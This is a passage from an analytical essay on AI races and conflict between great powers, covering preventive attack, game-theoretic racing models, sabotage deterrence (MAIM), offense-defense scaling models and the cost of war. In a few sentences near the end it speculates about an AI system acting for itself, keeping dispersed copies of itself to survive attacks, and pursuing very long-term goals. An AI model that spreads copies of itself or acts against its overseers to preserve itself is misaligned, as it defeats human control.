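- whether leaders think that conflict with the rival is inevitable, either as a war or as extreme demands once the rival is stronger.

The expected shift corresponds to the gap between *p* and *p*′ in the example. Beliefs about whether conflict is inevitable determine how harsh the trailing power expects later terms to be. The remaining variables, effectiveness and cost, allow for a possibility the example ruled out, that a limited attack could stop the leader without a general war.

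The danger is greatest when leaders believe that AGI will rapidly bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, and that the first mover's advantage will last. If AI spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, a trailing state has time to catch up and less reason to fight. Burdette and Demelash apply the variables to three scenarios and judge the probability of war to be low in absolute terms. They also find that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's. The later version of their study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, keeps both conclusions.

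The leading power may be more likely to attack than the trailing one. A state that already has AGI could use it to make an attack easier and more effective, whereas a state without it would be attacking a rival that may soon be able to punish it. Like any declining power, the leading power would attack because it expects to lose its advantage.

Whether the trailing power strikes also depends on what its leaders believe. Clark (2025) points out in *Import AI 430*, an issue of his AI research newsletter, that telling policymakers how powerful AGI could be might make an attack more likely. According to *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a review by the American think tank IAPS, a larger share of influential people in China than in the United States seem to doubt that language models will lead to superintelligence. If the doubters are wrong, China might not attempt a preventive attack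 even when it had the most reason to. But the review also predicts that China will track American projects closely, so its leaders could change their minds quickly.

### The race as a game

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that racing towards superintelligence raises the risk of war between great powers under the same assumptions that make the race attractive, namely that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states put their own survival first. RAND researchers have modelled parts of this argument as games between two countries.

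*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose between a baseline strategy and an accelerated one that gives less attention to reducing risk. Both choose at the same time, with the same information, and exactly one of them develops AGI. That country receives a payoff *A*, and the other receives *B*, which covers the benefits of adopting the first country's technology.

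Invented numbers can illustrate the incentives. Let *A* be 10 and *B* be 2. If both countries choose the same strategy, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, its chance is 80%. If the winner accelerated, both countries lose *C* because the resulting AGI is more dangerous. The payoffs to one country are as follows.

| Own strategy | Rival's strategy | Payoff if *C* = 2 | Payoff if *C* = 4 |
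|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Baseline | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Accelerated | Baseline | 6.8 | 5.2 |
| Baseline | Accelerated | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| Accelerated | Accelerated | 4.0 | 2.0 |

When *C* is 2, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma. Accelerating is better whatever the rival does, so both accelerate and each gets 4 instead of the 6 it would get if both kept to the baseline strategy. When *C* is 4, neither country gains by abandoning a joint baseline strategy, but a country that expects its rival to accelerate will accelerate too. This matches the main finding of Abraham and colleagues that countries race when the advantage of being first outweighs the perceived risk, and that greater perceived risk makes cooperation more stable but not guaranteed.

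Countries in that model can speed up but cannot attack each other. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) adds sabotage to a game between the United States and China. Mutual cooperation produces the highest economic growth, yet both countries choose sabotage when the game is played only once. Root then adds, in turn, "wonder weapons" (destabilising weapons made possible by an AGI breakthrough), repeated play and the option of a preemptive strike, and each addition makes the rivalry less stable.

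The finding on repeated play is surprising because repetition normally helps cooperation by letting each side punish a betrayal in the next round. A likely reason is that a wonder weapon could end the contest before the betrayed side can retaliate. Cooperation becomes possible again when Root includes cumulative risks that threaten both countries, such as misuse, the spread of dangerous systems or AI that does not share human goals. Both RAND models use payoffs their designers chose, so the results do not show how likely sabotage is.

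### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The prospect of sabotage could also keep the peace if it discouraged anyone from trying to dominate. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). They expect states to disable any rival AI project that threatens their survival, whether the rival would control a superintelligence or lose control of one. The methods range from covert operations that spoil a training run to physical attacks on data centres.

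In the power-shift example, sabotage offers the trailing power a third choice besides war and decline. If it can slow its fall from 40 points a year to 2, it no longer has a reason to start a war. But this fails if the sabotaged side retaliates so heavily that the trailing power ends up as badly off as it would be after a war.

The name Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) recalls mutual assured destruction, in which neither nuclear power can attack without suffering devastating retaliation. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, say the resemblance is limited. MAIM relies on disabling an AI project before it succeeds, and they compare it to American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme. They want it to give states several years to build a more verifiable arrangement.

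*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that states would move towards sabotage anyway, in a disorderly fashion, and proposes rules for it. States would publish a ladder of increasingly severe responses, discuss which projects they find intolerable, and accept inspections. They would also avoid protecting their AI projects so heavily that rivals saw the protection as a drastic escalation. The paper recommends building data centres in remote areas, where an attack would not kill large numbers of civilians.

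### Whether rivals could see a breakthrough coming

A state considering sabotage needs to know how close its rival is to superintelligence. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, doubts that a state can judge this reliably from its rival's chips, computing power and data centres, since better algorithms, new model designs and more efficient use of data may matter just as much. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with R1, a model that had needed far less money and infrastructure than its American competitors.

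A state might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and sabotage a harmless project, or it might fail to detect a new algorithm until it is too late. AI Frontiers adds that the spying needed to monitor a rival can also yield its secrets, so even defensive espionage would look like an attempt to win the race. States would also have a strong incentive to spread false information about their own progress.

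In the power-shift example, the trailing power could attack even if it thinks a breakthrough is unlikely. Suppose it is unsure whether a breakthrough is real. If it is, the trailing power's chance of winning a war will fall from 0.5 to 0.1 next year, and if not, the chance will stay at 0.5. The leader offers it the whole of this year's prize either way. If the trailing power expects the harshest terms later, waiting is worth 2.5 if the breakthrough is real and 8.6 if it is not. War now is worth 8, so it attacks if it puts the probability of a breakthrough above about 10%. If it expects the most generous terms, it attacks only if it puts that probability above about 72%. Better intelligence would prevent some mistaken attacks, but reassurance about how the leader would behave could prevent more.

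Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs raise the odds of conflict, but argue that any race to superintelligence would have these problems, with or without MAIM, and that inspections and open communication would reduce them. This answer is fair but incomplete, because a doctrine of acting before a breakthrough makes states depend more heavily on intelligence that may be wrong, at least until the inspections exist.

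### Where the red line lies

*Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Delaney, argues that the main contrast with nuclear deterrence is that a nuclear launch is unmistakable, while AI improves by small steps. No single step clearly justifies an attack, so the leading power could advance a little at a time. *Refining MAIM*, from the AI safety institute MIRI, similarly concludes that the MAIM proposal in its present form does not meet the conditions for stable deterrence, one of which is a clearly communicated red line.

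Hendrycks and Khoja do name a red line, an "intelligence recursion" in which AI systems carry out AI research with full autonomy. They think a large fleet of systems designing its own successors would clearly justify sabotage. David Abecassis, another critic, objects that a recursion might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, before anyone could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections give it months or years, and that states could agree on an earlier red line if it turned out to be faster. MAIM would therefore work best in a slower takeoff, where the temptation to attack is weaker.

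They also argue that deterrence can work without a precise line. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be. But everyone would notice if the American power grid failed. With AI, states may be unable to tell whether a rival has crossed the line. That ambiguity is more serious than uncertainty about the punishment.

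### Whether anyone would carry out the threat

Mazarr, a political scientist at RAND, argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney add that fear of retaliation might deter an attack. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a severe cyberattack, so China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. Developers could also rebuild destroyed data centres or move training elsewhere, and advances in distributed computing may make any single site less important.

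Hendrycks and Khoja think that today's projects are much easier to disrupt. Frontier data centres cost billions and give off too much heat to put underground easily. Security at most AI companies is lax, and states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Much of this disagreement is about how much damage an attacker must do. Destroying a country's whole AI industry may be impossible, but spoiling the most important training run could take only one insider or one successful intrusion. A commenter defending MAIM on Wildeford and Delaney's essay suggested that stealing the leader's model would also count as sabotage, because it narrows the gap.

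Even a credible threat might not stop the leader. Iskander Rehman, Mazarr and a third RAND researcher pointed out that a state which gives up its programme loses about as much as one whose programme is sabotaged. If both outcomes are worth 0 to the leader, success is worth 10, and sabotage fails one time in five, then racing is worth 2 on average and stopping is worth 0. The threat deters only if defying it brings some further harm, or if the leader gets something in return for stopping.

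Hendrycks and Khoja respond that threats would still be useful if the leader kept going, because it would have to spend money on protection instead of research and might avoid the methods most likely to provoke an attack. If it ignored every warning, its rivals would at least have learned its intentions. This is a good argument that MAIM could slow a race, but a weaker argument that it could prevent war, since a rival that is now sure of the leader's intentions has more reason to fight.

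### Riding out a breakthrough

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States prepare to survive a rival's breakthrough. The country would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces as they evolve. The strategy does not aim to win the AI race or slow it down. It is modelled on the developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry.

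Mazarr recommends a similar approach, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, watch each other's progress closely, invest enough to avoid falling far behind, and protect their societies against AI-enabled attacks. He thinks MAIM is based on a misunderstanding of the Cold War, when peace depended on each side's ability to retaliate and not on a standing threat to strike first. His case assumes that superintelligence will arrive through many small steps and at different times in different fields. If one breakthrough transformed everything at once, promises and investment would offer much less protection, though he believes resilience would still absorb some of the shock.

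Resilience helps in the power-shift example by limiting how much power the weaker side loses. If preparation keeps the trailing power's chance at 0.3 after the breakthrough instead of 0.1, peace is worth between 5.6 and 9.4 to it, compared with 8 for war. A deal becomes possible if the trailing power expects the leader to behave fairly well.

Protecting the leader's data centres has a less certain effect. Burdette and Demelash favour dispersed, hardened and redundant sites because they make a preventive attack more costly and less likely to work. MAIM, by contrast, depends on those sites remaining vulnerable. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might choose outright war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. Hardened data centres would therefore discourage limited attacks, but they could make a desperate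 state more willing to start a larger war unless that state was confident it could survive the leader's success.

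## How the offense-defense balance changes as military investment grows

If AI makes labour and manufacturing cheap, every power can afford far more drones, missiles and hacking attempts, and far more defenses against them. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, argue that these increases often don't cancel out, and that growth in both offense and defense can help attackers at first and defenders later. They base this argument on two simple models, which they illustrate with examples from the Second World War.

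### Measuring the balance

The offense-defense balance depends on the attacker's objective and the form of conflict. A state that could easily destroy a city, for example, may be unable to capture it.

Garfinkel and Dafoe describe a conflict with a general contest success function,

E[*S*] = *F*(*A*, *D*),

where *A* is the attacker's investment, *D* is the defender's, and E[*S*] is the success the attacker can expect. They measure the balance in two ways. *Success-from-a-ratio* is how well the attacker does when the two investments keep a fixed ratio, such as one to one. *Ratio-for-success* is *D* divided by the smallest *A* that achieves a chosen level of success, so a higher number means an easier attack.

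Scaling is how either measure changes as *D* grows. It is offensive if the measure rises and defensive if it falls. Garfinkel and Dafoe call it OD-scaling when the measure rises at low investment and falls at high investment.

Some older definitions of the offense-defense balance imply that it stays the same when both sides' investment grows in proportion. For example, if the balance is "3 to 1" because a state needs $3 million of forces to beat $1 million, then $6 million must beat $2 million. The common formula *C*₁^*m* / (*C*₁^*m* + *C*₂^*m*) has the same property, because doubling both sides' resources leaves the odds unchanged.

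### Invading across a defended border

Suppose an attacker could strike at any of *N* points along a border. The defender doesn't know which ones it will choose, so it spreads its army evenly and has *D*/*N* at each. The attacker masses its army at as many points as it can fill. No more than *M* units can usefully fight at one point, because crowded troops get in each other's way and make an easy target for artillery. Defenders fight from cover, so the attacker loses *B* units for every defending unit it overcomes. The force that breaks through is

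E[*S*] = Σ max(0, *a*ᵢ − *B* × min(*M*, *D*/*N*)), summed over *i* = 1 to *N*,

where *a*ᵢ = max(0, min(*M*, *A* − *M*(*i* − 1))) is the force the attacker sends to point *i*. It fills one point after another until it runs out of troops.

Garfinkel and Dafoe plot this for ten points, with *M* = 1 and *B* = 2. Some of the values are as follows.

| Defending force | Force that breaks through if the attacker's army is equal | Army the attacker needs to get 1 unit through |
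|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 2.8 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 5 |
| 4.5 | 0.4 | 10 |
| 5 | 0 | no army is large enough |

When each side has one unit, the defender has only 0.1 at each point. The attacker sends its whole army to one point, loses 0.2 and gets 0.8 through. When each side has four units, the attacker can fill four points, but it loses 0.8 at each. When each side has five, the defender has 0.5 at each point, which is enough to stop the densest possible attack.

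Beyond that threshold, *D* = *NM*/*B*, the size of the attacking army no longer matters, because the extra troops have nowhere to fight. A trailing power with five units would be safe from invasion by a leader with a hundred, but with only two units it would be in serious danger even from an attacker with ten, because six would get through. Growth therefore protects a weaker power only if that power reaches the threshold before the leader attacks.

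Whether there is an offensive phase also depends on how one measures success. If the attacking army is as large as the defending one, the share of it that breaks through falls from the start as both armies grow, from 80% to 60%, 40% and 20%. Only the absolute number of attackers that break through rises at first. The absolute number is the right measure if a certain number of tanks behind the lines can cut off the defender's supplies, but it is less appropriate if the defender's reserves have grown too.

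A much more complicated model with several dozen parameters, by Stephen Biddle and colleagues, produces the same pattern. Garfinkel and Dafoe also point to the Maginot Line, the French fortifications that German armies bypassed in 1940. France had not extended the line along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible that the defense would have done better if both sides had spent twice as much.

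### Finding flaws in software

The cyber model concerns zero days, which are software flaws that an attacker has found and the defender has not. A system contains *N* flaws, both sides search at random, and one unit of effort finds one flaw on average. The attacker can expect to acquire

E[*S*] = min(*N*, *A*) × (*N* − min(*N*, *D*)) / *N*

zero days. This is the number of flaws the attacker finds multiplied by the fraction the defender has missed. With ten flaws and equal effort, the attacker expects 0.9 zero days when each side spends one unit, 2.5 when each spends five, 0.9 when each spends nine and none when each spends ten.

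When attackers and defenders each put little effort into searching for software flaws, they rarely find the same ones, so the defender's repairs hardly hinder the attacker. The security researcher Eric Rescorla used this argument to question whether looking for flaws was worth the effort. The argument fails once the defender has found and repaired most of the flaws, because most flaws the attacker finds will already have been repaired.

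An attacker often needs only one way in. As an illustration, suppose a system has 20 flaws, each side finds each flaw independently with probability *x*, and the attacker succeeds if it finds at least one that the defender missed. The chance that a particular flaw gives the attacker a way in is *x*(1 − *x*), so the chance of a breach is

1 − [1 − *x*(1 − *x*)]²⁰.

| Chance of finding each flaw, *x* | Chance of a breach |
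|---|---|
| 0.01 | 18% |
| 0.05 | 62% |
| 0.50 | 99.7% |
| 0.95 | 62% |
| 0.99 | 18% |
| 0.999 | 2% |

Better tools on both sides make the system much less safe before they make it safer. When each side finds 95% of the flaws, the defender is no better off than when each finds 5%. The more flaws there are, the smaller the share each side can miss, and with 20,000 flaws, each could miss no more than about one in 100,000 for the chance of a breach to fall back to 18%. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) attributes this pattern to the defender having to find every flaw, while an attacker can use any one the defender missed.

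### When growth eventually favours defense

In Garfinkel and Dafoe's general model, an attack is a contest over many points, such as stretches of border or flaws in a program. Four conditions are together enough to produce OD-scaling:

- An attack on a fully defended point achieves almost nothing.
- With enough investment, the defender can fully defend every point.
- At some lower level of investment, the attacker can find a poorly defended point.
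- The attack as a whole fails if it fails everywhere, and achieves something if it succeeds anywhere.

Full coverage is the most demanding of these. It requires that the number of points be finite and not grow faster than the defender can cover them. A new kind of weapon can undo years of defensive investment by opening points that the defender has not covered.

*Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) claims to predict only the effects of changes in the quantity of force, not the effects of new forms of force, which are much harder to foresee. The first dreadnought battleship was a new form of force, whereas the race between Britain and Germany to build more of them was a change in quantity. Before the First World War, most analysts failed to recognise how far machine guns and barbed wire had shifted the balance towards defense. A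 fast takeoff would probably bring new weapons and larger arsenals at the same time, so the paper's models are a better guide to the periods between inventions than to the takeoff as a whole.

### Missiles and drones

Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that missile defense meets the coverage condition. They use a model by Alan Washburn and Moshe Kress in which an attacker fires *A* missiles at a warship and the defender divides *D* interceptors evenly among them. Each interceptor stops its missile with probability *P*, and each surviving missile hits the ship with probability *Q*. The expected number of hits is

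E[*S*] = *Q* × *A* × (1 − *P*)^(*D*/*A*).

Suppose the defender fires two interceptors at each missile, each interceptor has a probability *P* of 0.7 of stopping it, and a missile that isn't stopped has a probability *Q* of 0.8 of hitting the ship. Ten missiles then produce 0.72 hits on average, and a hundred produce 7.2. The same share of missiles hits in both cases, but a ship that could survive one hit may not survive seven. Adding interceptors would eventually reverse this only if the defender could fill the sky with them, and they would probably get in each other's way or destroy one another first. Garfinkel and Dafoe conclude that growth in missile numbers favours the attacker at every level.

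The defender's disadvantage grows slowly, though. With four interceptors per missile, the hundred-missile attack lands only 0.65 hits on average. The defender then needs 400 interceptors instead of 20, a twentyfold increase to counter a tenfold larger attack. A power with cheap enough interceptors could afford that.

An attacker can also give the defender more cheap targets to intercept. CNAS (2024), an American think tank, reports that Russian forces in Ukraine used long-range one-way drones to deplete Ukrainian interceptors and locate air defenses, which helped their more expensive missiles. In the model, this tactic raises *A* at little cost to the attacker and forces the defender to spread its interceptors more thinly.

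Drones might be easier to defend against with other drones. A defensive swarm could hover around what it protects, coordinate its movements and take on several attackers in turn, so it might be able to cover the surrounding air. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this outcome plausible but far from certain. *Swords and Shields*, an article on autonomous weapons, similarly argues that cheap swarms may overwhelm air defenses but that AI may also improve those defenses.

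The war in Ukraine suggests that drones may change the invasion model. *Drones and the Changing Character of War* (Davis, 2025) argues that cheap drones have created a "mass effect" that challenges the traditional practice of concentrating forces. If armies can no longer mass safely, *M* falls, and the defender needs fewer troops to hold the border. Halving *M* in the example lowers the threshold from 5 units to 2.5. But drones can also strike far behind the border, which gives the defender more points to protect and raises the threshold again.

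### Whether defenders repair what they find

The cyber model treats a flaw as harmless once the defender has found it. Suppose instead that the defender repairs only a fraction *r* of the flaws it finds. In the 20-flaw illustration, the chance that a particular flaw gives the attacker a way in becomes *x*(1 − *rx*). If each side finds 99% of the flaws but the defender repairs only 90% of those it finds, the chance of a breach is 90% instead of 18%.

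This problem became visible in 2026, when AI began to find flaws faster than people could repair them. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a programme that gave about 50 organisations early access to the company's model Claude Mythos Preview to secure their own software. Anthropic also used the model to search open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers. By May, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them, and some had asked the company to slow down.

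Anthropic (2026) counted 5,087 reported flaws of all severities by 2 November and knew of patches for 629 of them, about 12%. Some repairs go unrecorded, so the true share is probably higher, but a patch protects only the users who install it. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) called the low number of patches in the May figures puzzling and criticised Anthropic for withholding the details others would need to check its claims.

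Companies that control their own code can fix flaws faster. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* describes how it fixed 271 flaws that Mythos Preview found in Firefox, after an earlier search with a weaker model led to 22 fixes. If the two searches covered similar code, the weaker model found less than a tenth of the flaws, so even a careful defender had missed most of them. Mozilla argues that the remaining defects are finite and that defenders will be able to find them all. It also warns that code written with AI may become too complex for people to understand, in which case new flaws could appear as fast as anyone finds the old ones.

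Fixing software flaws in a hurry can itself cause damage. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that the number of publicly disclosed flaws passed 100,000 in November, more than double the total for 2025. It adds that outages at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the US Federal Aviation Administration suggest that rushed patches are breaking systems.

Attackers also learn where to look when a flaw is published, which the cyber model leaves out. The Costa Rica News' *AI Cuts the Time to Detect and Exploit Digital Vulnerabilities* cites industry reports that the typical time to exploit a flaw fell from 63 days in 2018 to about a week in 2025, while the median time organisations took to finish installing patches rose from 32 days to 43. A defender that publishes a flaw may therefore expose everyone who updates slowly.

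It is less clear whether attackers have gained overall, because finding more flaws has not yet led to a comparable rise in attacks. Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) reports that Google counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, up from 127 in all of 2025. The researchers suspect most of the growth comes from flaws that were already public. But Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck, whose data cover the first half of the year, told the podcast Open Source Security (2026) that the number of exploited flaws was not growing. Even by Google's figures, attackers had exploited only about one in 431 of the flaws disclosed in 2026.

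The cyber model also assumes that the two sides discover flaws independently, which may understate the defender's chances. Garfinkel and Dafoe find that defenders do better if both sides tend to find the same flaws, which could happen when they use similar tools. The blog post *Examine Your Assumptions* reports that two security firms using AI models from different developers found the same pair of flaws in the programming language PHP within days of each other. One case doesn't show how common this is. The overlap also helps only a defender that acts first, and according to The Costa Rica News, someone tried to exploit the PHP flaws four days before the official patch.

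### Biological attack

Garfinkel and Dafoe leave pathogens to future work, and their conditions only partly fit biology. A vaccine works against particular diseases and takes time to produce and distribute. An attacker could choose a pathogen that has no vaccine, so a defender that relied on vaccines alone might never achieve full coverage.

General protections such as clean indoor air, good masks and early detection are more promising, because they don't require the defender to know the agent in advance. Even imperfect protections can be enough. If each infected person would otherwise infect four others, the outbreak shrinks when measures prevent more than three quarters of infections. Some people would still fall ill, but the society would survive. Defense could therefore win at high investment, as long as the protections were in place before the attack or arrived soon after it.

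Germs may not harm machines, as Goldstein noted, but an AI system acting for itself might still need human workers to keep its power stations and chip factories running.

### The balance at technological maturity on Earth

At technological maturity, the assumption that no new kinds of attack will appear becomes nearly true by definition. A defender can then list everything it has to guard against, though it may still be unable to guard against all of it.

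Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) makes the best-known argument for pessimism. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn and asks whether the urn contains a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. This technology might be a weapon of mass destruction that small groups could easily make, or one that gave powerful states a strong incentive to strike first. He thinks a society could survive such a discovery with much stronger policing and global governance than exist today.

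Attack would keep the advantage permanently only if at least one such weapon remained cheaper to use than to stop. The defender would have to be unable to shield its targets, intercept the weapon or detect the preparations at an affordable cost. The weapon would also have to destroy something that the defender could neither replace nor keep in many places. Nuclear weapons already meet part of this description, since no ordinary building survives a nuclear explosion at close range. A state threatened by them has to rely on interception, dispersal or the threat of retaliation.

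The case for defense rests on making the attacker overcome several obstacles in a row. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists the need to penetrate every defense among the attacker's handicaps, and the need for only one success among the attacker's advantages. Both can be true, because an attack must get past every layer but only one attack has to succeed. If a system has four layers of defense and an attack gets past each with probability 0.1, one attempt in 10,000 succeeds. A thousand attempts then give the attacker about a 10% chance of getting in. A million attempts would make a breach almost certain, but three more layers would bring the chance back down to about 10%, so the defender can offset a thousandfold increase in attempts by less than doubling its layers.

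A seven-layer defense works only if the layers fail independently. If the same AI model ran all seven, one flaw in that model might let an attacker through every layer. The defender would also have to be able to afford the layers and maintain them without opening new gaps.

Dispersal could especially help an AI system, because it can keep working copies of itself in many places and an attacker would have to destroy them all. If an attack destroys each site with probability 0.99, at least one of 100 independent sites survives 63% of the time, and at least one of 500 survives more than 99% of the time. However, a surviving copy would not save the system's factories or territory, and the same missiles can reach every site on a single planet, which would not be true of sites around different stars.

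It is harder to show that defense would prevail than that offense would, because an attacker can choose where to strike and layered defenses must hold in every domain where a loss would be fatal. But a weapon that can devastate a rival may be useless for capturing its territory or computing hardware intact. Once military investment matures, Earth could therefore be easy to devastate but hard to conquer. This seems the more likely outcome if several powers survive long enough to saturate their defenses, though nobody has shown that any of the relevant defenses can be saturated.

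## What the offense-defense balance does to the frequency and cost of war

If conquest becomes easier, wars may become more common, but they may also become shorter, and fear of total defeat may make governments more reluctant to start them. Political scientists disagree about which of these effects is strongest, and nearly all their evidence comes from models and from past wars between human states.

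### Why easy conquest might cause more wars

Van Evera (1998), in *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War*, argues that war is far more likely when conquest is easy. The most obvious of his ten reasons is that aggressors lose less and succeed more often. But even a state that would otherwise be content with its borders has a motive to expand, because it can't easily defend them and knows that its neighbours can't easily defend theirs.

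Small changes in relative strength also matter more when attackers need less of an advantage to win. Suppose a surprise attack turns a state's 2-to-1 disadvantage into a 2-to-1 advantage. If an attacker needs three times the defender's forces to win, neither side could conquer the other before or after the surprise attack. If an attacker needs only 1.5 times as many, a state that was open to conquest can now conquer its rival. This makes striking first more attractive and strengthens the case for preventive attack, since a declining state has more to fear from each further loss of strength.

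Secrecy is also more valuable when conquest is easy. Governments hide their plans and forces, so rivals misjudge them, and treaties become harder to verify just when a small violation could be fatal. AI powers would have this problem and would also find it hard to observe one another's algorithms.

These dangers arise even if conquest only seems easy. Van Evera finds that the perceived balance has had larger effects than the real one, and that governments believe they have an offensive advantage more often than they actually do.

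### Disagreement over how to measure the balance

Van Evera suggests measuring the balance by the chance that a determined aggressor could conquer a state with similar resources. He counts defensive alliances as part of the balance, along with technology and geography. Fearon (1997), in *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*, objects that counting alliances comes close to saying that war is less likely when states act to avoid it. He would count only factors that states don't choose, such as technology and geography.

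Fearon also warns against mistaking one side's superiority for an offensive advantage. Historians often say that tanks favored the attacker in the 1930s, yet analysts in the 1970s thought the defender would have the advantage in a tank war between NATO and the Warsaw Pact. Germany may simply have learned to use tanks before its enemies did. Similarly, if the leading AI power used drones to overrun a rival that had none, its victory would show how far ahead it was, but not whether drones favor attackers.

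Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann would measure the balance by assuming that both sides use the available technology as well as possible. Fearon replies that the doctrines armies actually follow are a better guide to how states will behave. The two measures could differ widely in a fast takeoff, when armed forces would have little time to work out how best to use new technology.

He infers the balance from the wars themselves, taking long wars of attrition between equal opponents as evidence that defense was stronger, and short wars with decisive battles as evidence that offense was. On this measure, defense dominated in Europe from 1648 to 1789, and offense was stronger from 1815 to 1914. Yet wars were more frequent in the earlier period and, on average, bloodier. He suggests that leaders then could fight over border provinces with little risk to their own rule, whereas after Napoleon a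 lost war could bring a foreign army into the capital.

Some of the record supports the classic view. Neighbouring states have fought much more often than distant ones, and the great powers have not fought a major war with each other since they acquired nuclear weapons. Distance and nuclear weapons both favour the defender. Van Evera accepted Fearon's logic but found very few policymakers who had treated a strong offense as a reason for caution. Nobody can apply Fearon's method to AI weapons until a war has shown how they perform.

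### Why the middle of the range may be worst

Even if strong offense makes war more likely, it might make wars less costly. Bressler, Trager and Dafoe argue in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (2021) that states are best off when defense is strong, worst off when neither offense nor defense has much advantage, and in between when offense is strong.

In their model, two equal states each have resources worth 1 in every period. Each chooses a share *a* to spend on arms and, after seeing the other's choice, decides whether to attack. If neither attacks, they split disputed issues worth μ equally and face the same choices in the next period. If they fight, the loser gets nothing from then on. The winner takes all the disputed issues and the loser's territory, which is worth λ per period. It no longer needs arms, but the war costs it *c* per period.

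An attacker with arms *a*₁ defeats a defender with arms *a*₂ with probability

*ma*₁/(*ma*₁ + *a*₂),

where *m* is the offensive advantage. When *m* is 3, a defender needs three times the attacker's arms for an even chance. When *m* is 1/3, the attacker needs three times the defender's. If both attack at once, a coin toss decides who gets the attacker's advantage.

With δ again discounting benefits that come one period later, permanent peace is worth

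(1 − *a* + μ/2)/(1 − δ)

to each state. War is worth 1 − *a* + *pV*, where *p* is the chance of winning and

*V* = [μ − *c* + δ(1 + λ)]/(1 − δ).

For example, suppose μ = 0.4, λ = 1, *c* = 0.2 and δ = 0.6, which is roughly a 5% yearly discount compounded over a decade. Victory is then worth *V* = 3.5. In a world without arms or war, each state would get 3.

| Offensive advantage, *m* | Outcome | Share of resources spent on arms | Average payoff per state |
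|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | peace | 2% in every period | 2.94 |
| 0.33 | peace | 10% in every period | 2.75 |
| 0.5 | peace | 23% in every period | 2.43 |
| 1 | war | 88%, once | 1.88 |
| 3 | war | 66%, once | 2.09 |
| 10 | war | 29%, once | 2.46 |

As *m* rises from 0.1, each state has to spend more on arms to make an attack unprofitable. Peace breaks down when *m* reaches about 0.53 and deterrence takes a third of each state's resources. Just above that value the states fight, and they arm very heavily because the stronger army is likely to win.

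When *m* is much larger than 1, being the attacker matters more than having extra arms. If the two sides have equal forces and *m* is 1, an attacker that adds 10% to its arms raises its chance of winning from 50% to 52.4%. If *m* is 10, the same addition raises its chance only from 90.9% to 91.7%. Bressler and colleagues compare two of Napoleon's campaigns. In 1806 he attacked Prussia, where roads and farmland suited a fast offensive. He used the 160,000 men he had at hand and took Berlin in 19 days. Before invading Russia in 1812, he spent months assembling 685,000 men, most of whom died, deserted or were captured.

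Wars also end sooner when offense is strong. In the fullest version of the model, a war is a series of operations, each of which ends in stalemate with probability 1/(*m* + 1). The expected number of operations is 1 + 1/*m*, which is 11 when *m* is 0.1, 2 when *m* is 1, and 1.1 when *m* is 10. The table leaves out this benefit because it holds the cost of war fixed.

The savings on arms depend on states being impatient. A state that cared almost as much about the distant future as about the present would spend everything it had on winning, however large *m* was. AI systems with very long-term goals might behave like this, in which case the cost of war would fall only because wars were shorter.

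The model is not an argument for making conquest easier, because strong defense is still the best outcome in it and governments have often expected a short war and got a long one. In August 1914, France and Germany attacked each other within days because both thought offense had the advantage. Bressler and colleagues also find that nobody attacks, even when success is certain, if the cost of war, *c*, is greater than μ/2 + δλ, which is 0.8 in the example. They think nuclear weapons may already have this effect among many of the world's states.

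### When defeat is permanent

The U-shape already allows for permanent elimination, because the loser's payoff is zero forever. However, Bressler and colleagues judge welfare by adding the two states' payoffs, which hides the loser's outcome. When *m* is 10 in the example, the winner gets 4.21 and the loser 0.71. Their average payoff is slightly higher than under the heavily armed peace at *m* = 0.5, but the loser would have had 2.43 there.

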